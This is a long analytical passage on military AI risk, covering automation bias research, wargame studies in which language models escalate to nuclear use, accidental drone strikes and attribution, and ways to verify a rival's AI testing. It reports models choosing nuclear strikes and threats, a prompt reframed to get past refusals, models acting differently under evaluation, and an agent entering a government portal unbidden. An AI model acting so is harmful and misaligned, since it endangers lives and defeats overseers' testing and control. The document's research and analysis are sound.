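Other officers might not doubt the machine as Petrov did. Psychologists call the tendency to rely on automation more than it deserves "automation bias" and the tendency to reject its advice too readily "algorithm aversion," and either can cause deaths. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

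To measure both tendencies, Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all of whom were 25 or younger and had been to university. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds an adviser then offered an opinion, and the participant could change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI program or a human analyst, whether its advice was right, and whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing.

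In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. These figures include trials in which the AI was right. Adjusted to cover only trials in which it was wrong, the rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public. Officers who behaved like these cadets would act on about eight of every 100 wrong recommendations from a planning tool.

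The cadets did no better at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues classed 44 per cent of the cadets' trials as algorithm aversion, compared with 45 per cent of the public's. That measure is doubtful because the number of trials is about what the design would produce if it included every easy round with AI advice. The figure probably includes many cadets who kept their answers because they already agreed with the AI.

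The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when they believed that the adviser was well tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they believed that it was still in testing. The public hardly reacted to the description of the adviser's testing. The researchers had decided at random who would get good advice, so the description was no guide to whether the adviser was right, although it is sensible in general to trust a well-tested adviser more. If an army bypasses its tests and still tells its officers that a tool is well tested, the officers who have learned to take testing seriously may be misled the most.

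The results are encouraging, but they come from students who earned a few bonus points for identifying drawings of aircraft. The cadets were also better at the task before they received any advice, scoring 77 per cent when practising compared with 52 per cent for the public, though the adjusted figures account for this. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. They could not measure what happens when a system misses a threat and gives no warning.

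Good training also cannot help much if the rules themselves require too much trust in the system. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to approve Lavender's targets were probably wrong. They interpret later reporting by the Washington Post to mean that commanders had decided how much error to accept. If so, officers who followed the commanders' rules were not showing a bias that training could correct.

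In a 2016 review, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people make more automation errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If a drone labels people correctly all summer, its operators could therefore stop checking its labels before the first snow, which might make it less accurate.

### Language models in simulated crises

A language model adviser can suggest what to do as well as identify what is there. Researchers have tested this mostly by having models play the leaders in imaginary crises.

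Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran an influential early experiment in 2024 with five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. In each simulation, one model played all eight countries over 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Every model escalated at first, and the researchers found no pattern that would predict when. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and describes similar results from 12 newer models. The most aggressive of the original five was a version of GPT-4 that had not gone through the usual training on human feedback, so its behavior was a poor guide to that of the models a ministry would buy.

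Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment to see whether an ordinary user could reduce the escalation. They used one small model, ran each version ten times, and scored actions from −2 for steps towards peace to 60 for a nuclear attack. The average score was 6.37 before any changes. It fell by 48 per cent when they made the model's answers less random, and by 57 per cent when they asked the model to write down its thoughts on de-escalation before it acted. With the second change, there were no nuclear attacks.

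Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. If their result holds for larger models, a ministry could remove much of the danger with very little effort. But the experiment shows that an instruction of a few dozen words can greatly change a model's behaviour, so a careless instruction might do as much harm as theirs did good. A lower score also doesn't establish that the advice was better, because they did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. A model that always advised calm would give the wrong advice during a real attack.

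The most alarming results with newer models come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from it. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

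The game's rules partly explain this. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, so a model that backed down usually lost some. All-out nuclear war happened three times, but in two of those cases a model had chosen a less extreme action and a built-in accident rule raised it to the maximum.

In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of those without a deadline and in all eight with one. A ministry that tested the model only in open-ended crises would have thought it cautious. Its opponents made the same mistake. In one game, Claude was close to victory with one turn left and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the change.

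*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a different method and found much less nuclear use. It asked eight models multiple-choice questions about 151 situations, varied the country and the wording, and repeated every question five times, which gave about 380,000 answers. Nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers to the crisis questions. Threats were much more common, and threats and nuclear use together made up 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

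The answers were also unstable. When the models were asked the same crisis question five times, with only the order of the options changed, they gave the same answer every time in just 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, they chose both a nuclear and a non-nuclear option at least once. A staff officer who asks such a model once might bring the president a recommendation to make a threat, while a colleague who asks the same question is advised to wait. The answers also varied by country. Across the models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines.

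Even the language of a test can change its result. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the last move in a contest that a nuclear attack would win at no risk. In one version, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already ahead, it launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Five of the nine models showed no such effect and launched in most runs whatever the language. If allies each tested the same AI adviser in their own language, they might disagree about whether it was safe.

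### From the simulation to the cabinet room

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, and its record shows how much the results depend on the design.

| Study | What GPT-5.2 faced | How often it used nuclear weapons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jensen and colleagues | One multiple-choice question about a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | A long game without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | A game with a deadline | 100% of games |
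| Touchent | A final move, in English, against a country that could not retaliate | 100% of runs |

None of these figures estimates how often a real crisis would end in nuclear war. Touchent told the model in the prompt that its leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians. Touchent also presented the choice as a move in an academic game, because some models refused to answer a direct question. Real leaders can ask for more information, consult allies, send a private message or ignore the adviser, and most of them are afraid of nuclear war.

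The experiments are better at showing that an adviser can fail, and under what conditions, than at showing whether a model is worse than a person. A single game in which a model recommends nuclear use disproves the claim that it never does. Comparisons within one study are also fairly informative, because the rules stay the same while the deadline, wording or language changes. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a 2024 wargame about a crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

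The language-model studies didn't include a leader reading the advice, and the West Point study didn't simulate a crisis. Before relying on such a tool, a ministry could put its own staff in a simulated crisis with the exact version they would use, set a deadline, repeat the same questions, and include some advice that the testers know is wrong. CSET recommends involving senior decision-makers in such tests as much as possible. A minister who accepted a false report of rocket teams in an exercise might ask to see the pictures before accepting a similar report again.

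## How the other side reads an accident

In the border case, the minister can ask to see his drone's sensor data, but the neighbouring country's commander, whose ski patrol the drone has just shot, cannot. The commander knows where the shot came from and how many people it hit, and he has perhaps ten minutes to decide whether it was deliberate.

When a drone fires on a neighbouring state's patrol, the neighbour sees the same attack whether the drone was ordered to fire, followed its instructions in a way nobody wanted, or malfunctioned. In the second case, its owners might have cleared it to fire on armed people who crossed the frontier, and the patrol might have strayed fifty metres over the line in fog. The software would have recognised the soldiers correctly and applied its rule, where a human sentry would have shouted at them to go back. In a malfunction, the software might have mistaken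 the soldiers' radio masts for rockets.

Commanders cannot foresee every situation on a disputed border. When they send an autonomous system there, they commit themselves in advance to certain actions, as CNAS pointed out in 2021. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far they have committed themselves. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, a 2018 article in Strategic Studies Quarterly, describes how such weapons are usually classified by degree of human control. With a human "in the loop", a person selects and engages each target, while with a human "on the loop", the machine does this under supervision. The same drone might fly in either mode, and its owners could have changed the mode earlier that day.

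The commander does have some clues. Governments that order an attack usually prepare for what comes next, so he can check whether the other side's artillery is moving or someone is jamming his radios. A single shot at an unimportant target suggests a mistake. But a cautious aggressor might start with a single shot to see what happens, and a fault in shared software could make a dozen drones fire on the same morning, which would look deliberate.

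### How much a strike proves

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes his problem more precise. The numbers here are illustrative. Let *d* be the chance of a deliberate strike in a given week and *a* the chance of an accidental one, counting both faults and unwanted permissions. If the two kinds look the same and never happen in the same week, the chance that a strike was deliberate is

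*d* / (*d* + *a*)

Suppose that in a crisis week *d* is 2 per cent. If the drones are well tested, *a* is 0.1 per cent, and if they are poorly tested it is 1 per cent.

| In 1,000 crisis weeks | Well-tested drones | Poorly tested drones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deliberate strikes | 20 | 20 |
| Accidental strikes | 1 | 10 |
| Chance that a given strike was deliberate | 95% | 67% |

Suppose also that the commander retaliates only when he is more than 80 per cent sure that a strike was deliberate, which is sensible if he thinks retaliating for an accident is four times as bad as letting a deliberate strike pass. If he wrongly assumes that the drones are well tested, he will be 95 per cent sure after every strike and will always retaliate. He will then retaliate for accidents in 1 per cent of weeks instead of the 0.1 per cent he expects. If he knows that testing was poor, he will be only 67 per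 cent sure and will not retaliate, even for the 20 deliberate strikes.

If an unanswered deliberate strike counts as one point of harm and retaliation for an accident counts as four, the commander loses 4 points in 1,000 weeks against well-tested drones. Against poorly tested drones, he loses 40 points if he believes they are well tested and 20 if he knows they are not. Knowing the truth halves his losses, but they are still five times what they would be if the other state had tested its drones properly.

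The result depends heavily on how tense the week is. In a quiet week, the probability of a deliberate strike might be 0.01 per cent, and a strike by a well-tested drone would then be an accident ten times out of eleven. The commander could safely wait for an explanation without knowing anything about the tests. In the crisis week, his decision changes when the accident rate passes 0.5 per cent, so even a rough idea of how well the other side tests its drones could be enough for him to decide.

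### "It was a malfunction"

A state with a reputation for poor testing is more believable when it blames a malfunction, and it can abuse this. A neighbour that retaliates only when it is more than 80 per cent sure a strike was deliberate will hold back as long as deliberate strikes are no more than four times as common as accidents. With well-tested drones, the state could order strikes in up to 0.4 per cent of weeks without retaliation, but with poorly tested ones it could order them in up to 4 per cent of weeks, twice the rate in the example, and blame the software each time.

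A government that passes off an attack as a malfunction has to admit that its weapons are unreliable, which lowers the confidence of its allies and its own troops. It also has to accept the real accidents that unreliable weapons cause. The excuse becomes less believable if the malfunctions keep hitting radar stations and never anything without military value. A government that wants to deny an attack might find it easier to use soldiers without insignia or a hired hacker.

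A state that tests its drones well has far fewer accidents, but when one happens, it is harder to convince a neighbour that the strike was not deliberate. Suppose that a government grounds all its drones within an hour of an accident 80 per cent of the time, while a government that ordered the strike does so only 20 per cent of the time, because it wants to keep using them. If the drones are poorly tested, grounding them lowers the neighbour's estimate of the chance that the strike was deliberate from 67 to 33 per cent. If they are well tested, the estimate falls only from 95 to 83 per cent, and the neighbour still retaliates.

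*New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a state's claim of a malfunction is easier to believe if the state had already disclosed the weakness that caused the incident. (Two of the four authors worked at OpenAI, the American AI company.) Such a disclosure could also limit false claims of malfunction. If a ministry had warned its neighbour that its drones sometimes misidentify people in snow, it could plausibly blame that weakness for the death of a ski patrol in January, but not for the destruction of a bridge in July. The drawback is that an enemy could use the warning to fool the drones.

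### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, near the end of the Iran-Iraq War, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the cruiser shot the airliner down with two missiles. The crew believed it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them, although the ship's combat system had recorded it climbing. The captain intended to fire, so this was a human mistake rather than a machine's, but Iran's leaders had to answer the same question as the commander on the border.

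The first American explanation was wrong in important details. Within hours, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that the aircraft had been descending outside the commercial air corridor. The Navy's investigators later found that it had been climbing inside the corridor. President Reagan expressed regret but called the shooting a proper defensive action, and in 1990 the captain received a medal for his time in command.

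Iran called the attack deliberate and took its case to the UN Security Council. American warships had been escorting Kuwaiti tankers through the Gulf since 1987, and in April 1988 they had sunk Iranian vessels and attacked oil platforms, so Iranians could easily see the downing of the airliner as the next step in a campaign. Many also found it hard to believe that a ship with such advanced radar could mistake an Airbus for a fighter. The careful owner's problem applies here too, because a weapon's mistakes look more intentional when it has a better reputation.

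Iran did not start a war with the United States. Two weeks later it accepted a UN ceasefire with Iraq, and its letter to the Secretary-General mentioned the airliner. Historians often argue that Iran's leaders feared the United States was about to join the war openly on Iraq's side. Misreading the accident may therefore have helped to end the war, although Iran was also losing ground and short of money and might have accepted the ceasefire anyway.

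Americans had been just as quick to assume the worst five years earlier. Reagan called the Soviet attack on the Korean airliner a massacre and a crime against humanity, but American intelligence analysts soon concluded that the Soviet air defence forces had probably taken it for a spy plane. Each government called its own shooting a defensive mistake and the other's a crime.

In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families of the Iranian victims $61.8 million without admitting legal responsibility. Compensation is useful because the injured state can demand it without first proving intent. In the milder version of the two-state game, the more an accident cost the ministry, the less confidence it needed in its rival before it would test fully. A neighbour could therefore give the ministry a reason to test by demanding payment after every accident instead of responding with shellfire.

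### An agent in a government portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI program that carries out tasks by itself, entered an Australian government portal without anyone intending it to. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion to the government in September.

The case is civilian, and Australia is an American ally, so its officials had little reason to suspect an attack. If a Chinese company's AI agent had entered an American portal during a crisis over Taiwan, or an American company's agent a Chinese one, officials would have had much more reason to suspect the rival's intelligence service. They would also have had to work out whether the company was acting for its government.

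Disclosing an accident after three months is much too late to prevent a misunderstanding in a crisis. A company or an army may be slow to disclose an accident because it is embarrassed or because it has not noticed the accident. Better logs would help only with the second problem. If the owner has not noticed the accident, its government will honestly deny it when the other side calls, and the denial will later look like a lie.

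Governments have been slow to admit accidents too. Iran's forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020, killing 176 people, and officials denied it for three days before admitting human error. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan and took two days to acknowledge it publicly. India blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance, but in August it dismissed three officers for not following procedure.

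### Games about machines and intentions

Researchers have used wargames to study how people interpret what machines do. RAND, an American research organisation, published the results of one in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the game's scenario, China was the dominant power in East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and every side had AI and autonomous systems. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation has published a move-by-move account of the game.

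The Americans began with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI adviser. The attack had little effect because the carrier was too old-fashioned to depend on the adviser. Japan and the United States then held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims, and set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous, but China only watched. Its AI next sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The move bewildered the Americans, who saw no point in it, and the blockade failed.

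In the game, China turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. It also shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States decided this was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine. China answered with a large missile attack on their fleets, which suffered damage and casualties and withdrew. The game ended there with China declaring victory, though the American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

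In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), lead researcher Yuna Wong recalls that her team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. The deaths on the submarine ended that idea. "It was a different game after that," she says. The Chinese players may have thought sinking an uncrewed ship carried little risk, but it led their opponents to send forces that soon killed people.

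No machine malfunctioned in the game. The single-destroyer blockade was closer to an unwanted permission, since the AI acted within its authority but baffled everyone on the other side. RAND lists the speed of autonomous systems as a cause of the game's inadvertent escalation, but the two moves that enlarged the war most, sinking the submarine and firing on the fleets, seem to have been human decisions. The game is therefore better evidence that misreading causes escalation than that speed does. It is also only one game, and other players might have ended it differently.

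RAND concluded that escalation is least likely when humans make the decisions and machines are in danger. The reverse, with machines deciding and people in danger, is the worst combination because nobody can stop a bad decision and the victims have families. Japan and the United States had stayed closer to the safer combination, but this left China to set the pace. The border case has the worst combination, since software decides whether to shoot and the neighbour's soldiers, who patrol on skis, are in danger.

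*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that tested how much depends on identifying the attacker. Fifty participants, 17 of them current or former American officials, split into four groups and role-played a meeting of the president's security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it.

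The participants wanted incompatible responses depending on who or what had caused the attack. If China had done it, they would treat it as an act of war and move to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted China in an international coalition. If an AI system outside anyone's control had done it, they wanted to work with China quickly to contain the system. A government that guessed wrong could mobilise against the country whose help it needed most. Participants also asked for a way to tell an accident from an intentional attack.

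They did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. The commander on the border can likewise act before deciding whether someone ordered the shot, by pulling his patrols out of range, spreading out his vehicles and jamming any drone that comes near.

In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three survey experiments on a representative sample of Americans. They varied how much autonomy the machine had and measured, among other things, how far people blamed the drone's operators when a mistake killed civilians. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, another survey experiment, examined whether concerns about accidents and about who would be responsible affected attitudes to autonomous weapons. Both studies help to explain whether voters would tolerate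 such weapons, but neither measures how an injured country would respond.

CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* (2017) comes closer. In 2016 its researchers asked experts and members of the public about three scenarios to learn whether people treat drones differently from crewed aircraft, including whether they would be more willing to shoot a drone down. They did not compare reactions to accidents with reactions to ordered actions. In a more direct experiment, researchers would tell officials that a foreign drone had killed some of their country's soldiers, vary the information given about the drone's testing, and ask whether the officials would retaliate.

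### From one shot to many

Even if the commander on the border waits for his government, the drones on both sides may act first. CNAS warned that autonomous systems can set each other off in unexpected ways, as trading programs have done in financial markets. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, after automated trading worsened a wave of selling. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* summarises the worry that armed forces could have a "flash war" in the same way. Share prices began to recover in 2010 after a Chicago exchange halted trading in an important contract for five seconds, but two hostile armies have no equivalent body that can halt them both.

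A hypothetical example shows why nobody can predict such an exchange by knowing only one side's system. Suppose each army has a system that answers drones with drones. One sends 1.5 drones for every one that arrives, and the other sends 0.6. Each full round then multiplies the number of drones by 0.9, and after ten rounds it has fallen to about a third. If a software update raises the second army's response to 0.8, each round multiplies the number by 1.2, and after ten rounds it is six times as large. At one round a minute, this takes no longer than the commander had to decide.

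Armies feel pressure to let machines act without waiting for a human, because waiting could mean losing. Robert Work, then the American deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if a competitor's machines made decisions faster than people, even if the decisions were bad. Horowitz describes how this pressure could extend to nuclear forces. A government that fears losing a conventional war within hours might give local commanders authority to launch nuclear weapons, or plan to launch them as soon as it receives warning of an attack.

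The Soviet Union built something like this during the Cold War. By most accounts, if its Perimeter system detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. But Horowitz notes that speed can also help, because software that recognised a missile launch sooner would give leaders more time to think, provided that it was right.

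If staff officers on each side ask a language model how to respond, its advice may push them in the same direction. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states with a long border dispute. The paper argues that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation in such games, which makes it hard to remove.

Suppose instead that both governments quickly agree that the first shot was a mistake. The ministry orders its drones home, but two of them are in a valley with no radio contact and continue their patrol. One fires again an hour after the minister apologises. CNAS compares this problem to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought after their governments had signed a peace treaty, because the news had not arrived. The second strike makes the apology seem false to the neighbour. A drone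 that flies home whenever it loses contact would avoid this, but an enemy could then send it home by jamming its radio.

By evening the neighbour's public has seen the names and photographs of the dead. Its prime minister may privately believe that the system malfunctioned and still feel that she has to respond, especially if she has promised to defend the border. The other country's minister may lose his job if he admits that he skipped the winter trials, so he has a motive to say that the patrol was on the wrong side of the line. That would turn an accident into a territorial claim, which is much harder for the neighbour to overlook.

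### Have accidents started wars?

The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that no wars are accidental, though governments often fail to foresee how long and bloody they will be. In a 1995 article, *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and counted only three in which a state attacked mainly because it thought it was about to be attacked: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. If states rarely start wars out of that fear, a misread accident should rarely be enough to start one.

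A recent case fits this view. The missile that India fired in 2022 flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan, a nuclear-armed rival, and Pakistan protested and demanded a joint investigation but did not retaliate. Restraint was easier than it would be after an accident that killed a patrol, because nobody had died and the missile carried no live warhead.

Leaders who want to avoid a war may also choose to treat an attack as an accident. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, which it said had entered its airspace. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that they had fired on purpose, but President Trump said he found it hard to believe that this was intentional and suggested that someone "loose and stupid" had done it. He approved a strike on Iran and then called it off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed drone.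 Ambiguity about intent helped him to step back, as did the absence of American deaths.

Shoker and colleagues add that, by March 2024, autonomous weapons in Ukraine had not appeared to provoke more escalation than remotely piloted drones. They caution that the comparison is difficult because people disagree about which weapons count as autonomous, and because drone strikes often bring retaliation anyway. Russia and Ukraine were also already at war, so an accident there could not start a war between them.

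States have sometimes read a likely accident or a false alarm as an attack. In February 1898 the American battleship Maine exploded in Havana harbour, killing more than 250 sailors. A naval court blamed a mine, newspapers blamed Spain, and the two countries were at war by late April. In 1976 a team led by Admiral Hyman Rickover concluded that the cause was probably a fire in the ship's coal bunker. In August 1964 American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported a second attack by North Vietnamese boats. The attack almost certainly never happened, and the crews had misread radar and sonar signals in bad weather. President Johnson ordered air strikes within hours, and Congress gave him broad authority to use force.

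The United States had other reasons to fight in both cases. Many Americans already wanted Spain out of Cuba, and Johnson's advisers had been preparing to attack North Vietnam. An accident is most dangerous when it gives leaders a reason to do what they were already considering. Full testing might not have prevented those wars, but it would leave leaders with fewer such reasons.

The historical record is also too short to rule out a serious risk. Suppose historians listed 100 grave military accidents between rivals since 1945, none of which led to war. By the same arithmetic as for clean trials, this would rule out only a risk above about 3 per cent per accident, so the true risk could be 3 per cent or 0.03 per cent. If new weapons raised the number of such accidents from one a year to ten, the chance of at least one war in a year would be 26 per cent at the higher risk and 0.3 per cent at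 the lower. People also decided whether to fire back in nearly all the past accidents, so the record is a poor guide to what would happen if software made that decision.

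## What one state can verify about another's testing

In the border case, the neighbour's commander loses half as much when he knows the drones had little testing as when he wrongly believes they had plenty. He can't find out by asking, because a ministry that skipped its winter trials would describe its testing in much the same words as one that held them. He needs evidence that would look different in the two cases.

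Some experts doubt that anyone can get such evidence about software. The US National Security Commission on AI called arms control for AI weapons "currently technically unverifiable", a judgement that the German physicist Jürgen Altmann quotes and disputes (Altmann, 2024, *Verification Is Possible*). Both were discussing whether a weapon can choose its own targets. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, a brief for CSET, likewise asks whether a system contains AI and what that AI controls, and sets aside rules on how thorough testing should be. Checking whether an army tested its drone is a different task, and parts of it are easier.

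### Four things to check

The neighbour might want to know whether the ministry has a test process, whether this model of drone went through it, whether the drones on the border run the software that passed, or whether they behave as the ministry claims.

| What the neighbour checks | Evidence it needs | How a cheat could defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A test process exists | Rules, ranges, staff and budgets | Keep the test office but waive its tests |
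| This drone went through it | Test plans, dated records, witnesses | Forge the records, or test a specially prepared drone |
| The drone in service is the tested version | Fingerprints of the software, taken at the test and again on the border | Load different software when the inspectors leave |
| The drone behaves as declared | Trials, records of real shots, observation from outside | Make the drone behave well only when someone is watching |

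A state can pass one check and fail another. The United States would easily pass the first check because its law on operational testing is public, but a foreign commander could learn little from that law about the testing of a particular cheap drone.

The behaviour of a rival's drone matters most to a state and is also the hardest thing to check. Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz write in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. A state has the same difficulty with its own models. But it can find out whether a rival flew a drone in snow last January without having to verify how the drone will behave in future.

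Verification can also be useful without being certain. Mittelsteadt quotes Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, who thought verification was good enough if it exposed any militarily significant violation in time to respond. For the border drone, that means exposing a violation before a crisis. A slower or weaker check can still discourage violations by a ministry that isn't sure it would escape detection.

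### Documents, observers and laboratories

Under an agreement called the Vienna Document, members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe already exchange photographs and technical details of their conventional weapon types, such as the calibre of a tank's main gun. No treaty requires anything similar for tests of military AI. If one did, a defence ministry might list its armed drones and give the place, date, weather and result of every trial.

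A ministry can easily lie when it declares what tests it has run, but the details give the neighbouring state something to check. If the ministry claims 40 flights at a named range in January, satellite pictures from that month should show tracks in the snow and vehicles beside the runway. A vague declaration is much less useful, even if it is true.

The ministry could also leave its rushed drones off the list. International nuclear inspectors had this problem, especially before the 1990s, when their system concentrated on sites that governments had declared. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), the system repeatedly missed undeclared sites, although governments abandoned the weapon programmes involved, or others discovered them, before they produced a bomb. Stored drones are easier to hide than a uranium plant, but they have to leave storage to patrol a border, and the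 neighbour can then ask why they aren't on the list.

The Vienna Document also sets a precedent for observed trials by providing for foreign officers to watch military manoeuvres. At a winter trial, they could see the snow, the skiers and what the drone did without seeing its code. Shoker and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for language models, in which officials from two or more countries would try to provoke a model into harmful answers and watch how it responded. This would reveal less about the model's design than handing it over, though Shoker and colleagues caution that no amount of questioning can reveal everything a model can do.

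The ministry could cheat by bringing a better drone than the ones on the border. The observers could prevent this by picking a drone from an operational unit on the morning of the test. The ministry might also have a hidden pilot steer the drone by radio, so the observers should listen for signals or block them. A language model might recognise the visit as a test and behave differently than it would in use, which is the problem of evaluation awareness again.

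If the ministry won't let its neighbour's officers onto the range, a laboratory in a third country could run the trials and report only whether the drone passed. Chemical inspectors work partly this way, sending samples to approved laboratories in several countries. For military AI, a laboratory that both rivals trust is still only an idea. Shoker and colleagues treat the work of the British and American AI safety institutes as a useful template, but don't expect those institutes to set the rules between armed forces. A neutral laboratory would attract spies because it would know the weaknesses of several countries' weapons. Its certificate would also cover only the drone it received.

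### Fingerprints and sealed records

Inspectors could link that certificate to the drones on the border by using a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file of any size. In Mittelsteadt's example, the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis become 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, changing one letter gives a completely different code, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from the code.

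At the end of the winter trials, the inspectors would record a hash of the drone's software, a 64-character code computed from its files. In spring they would hash the software in use at the border and compare the two codes. If the codes match, the software is the same, and the inspectors can establish this without reading the software. Companies use hashes every day, but using them to inspect a rival's weapons is still a proposal.

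A match shows only that the software is the same, so a drone never tested in snow can still have a matching fingerprint. The ministry could also load different software an hour after the inspectors left. Mittelsteadt suggests attaching a device that hashes the software at intervals and broadcasts the resulting hash, but a cheating state might feed it an old copy of the software while another computer flies the drone. He also considers a sensor that detects changes in the faint radio emissions of the drone's electronics. In research for the Pentagon, a similar method detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time, but on a real border, ageing chips, power lines and jammers could trigger false alarms. Looking for AI chips, another of his methods, wouldn't help here, because tested and untested drones both have them.

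A different use of hashes comes from Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. They wanted to check, after an attack, whether a human had ordered it. Their scheme works like this:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls and the commands, and the state keeps this record.
2. A "glass box", whose design is open to everyone, stores a hash of the record with the time of the command.
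3. The station sends this code to a second glass box on the weapon, which also records the moment of firing. The command must come first.
4. An international organisation collects the codes during inspections. They reveal nothing about the fighting.
5. If somebody later questions the attack, the state hands over the original record, and the organisation checks that it still gives the same code.

In his 2024 article, Altmann adds that the organisation could choose attacks to check, either at random or on suspicion, and ask for the records months later, when the information no longer matters to the fighting. He expects the cost to be negligible, since armed forces already record their remote attacks. But engineers still have to develop and test the scheme, and nobody has systematically studied how a state might cheat it.

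The same boxes could seal test records. During each winter trial, a box on the drone would take a hash of the video, the labels the software assigned, and the time. If the drone later shot a ski patrol, the ministry could not write a test report in February and date it January, because no hash from January would match it. It also couldn't change a bad result without being detected.

The ministry could still fly 30 trials and show the inspectors only the best ten, so the box should number every flight and the ministry should have to explain any missing numbers. A worse problem is that a seal can only show that nobody has altered the record, and the trial itself could still be rigged. If the "skiers" were soldiers standing still in bright sunshine, the record would be authentic but the trial would be nearly useless. Somebody who understands testing would have to watch at least part of the video.

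### Showing a result without the design

The most ambitious proposals would let the neighbour test the ministry's software without seeing it. Nuclear inspectors did something comparable under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, when they had to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. They did this by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads, without opening a missile.

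To test the drone's recognition software, the ministry would load it into a sealed computer, and the neighbour would load thousands of pictures of skiers, shepherds and rocket teams. The computer would run the test, release the score and the software's hash, and erase everything else. Inspectors could then use the hash to check whether the software used on the border is the same version.

Both sides would have to trust that computer. The ministry would worry that it secretly copied the software, and the neighbour would worry that it gave a false score. Fujimoto and Benz call building a machine that every country trusts for such measurements an unprecedented technical and diplomatic challenge. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists tamper-proof hardware that protects secrets as something researchers still have to develop. Commercial tools alone are unlikely to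 meet this need. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which describes itself as cautiously optimistic about AI verification, would be surprised if industry reached the level of security that states demand in arms control.

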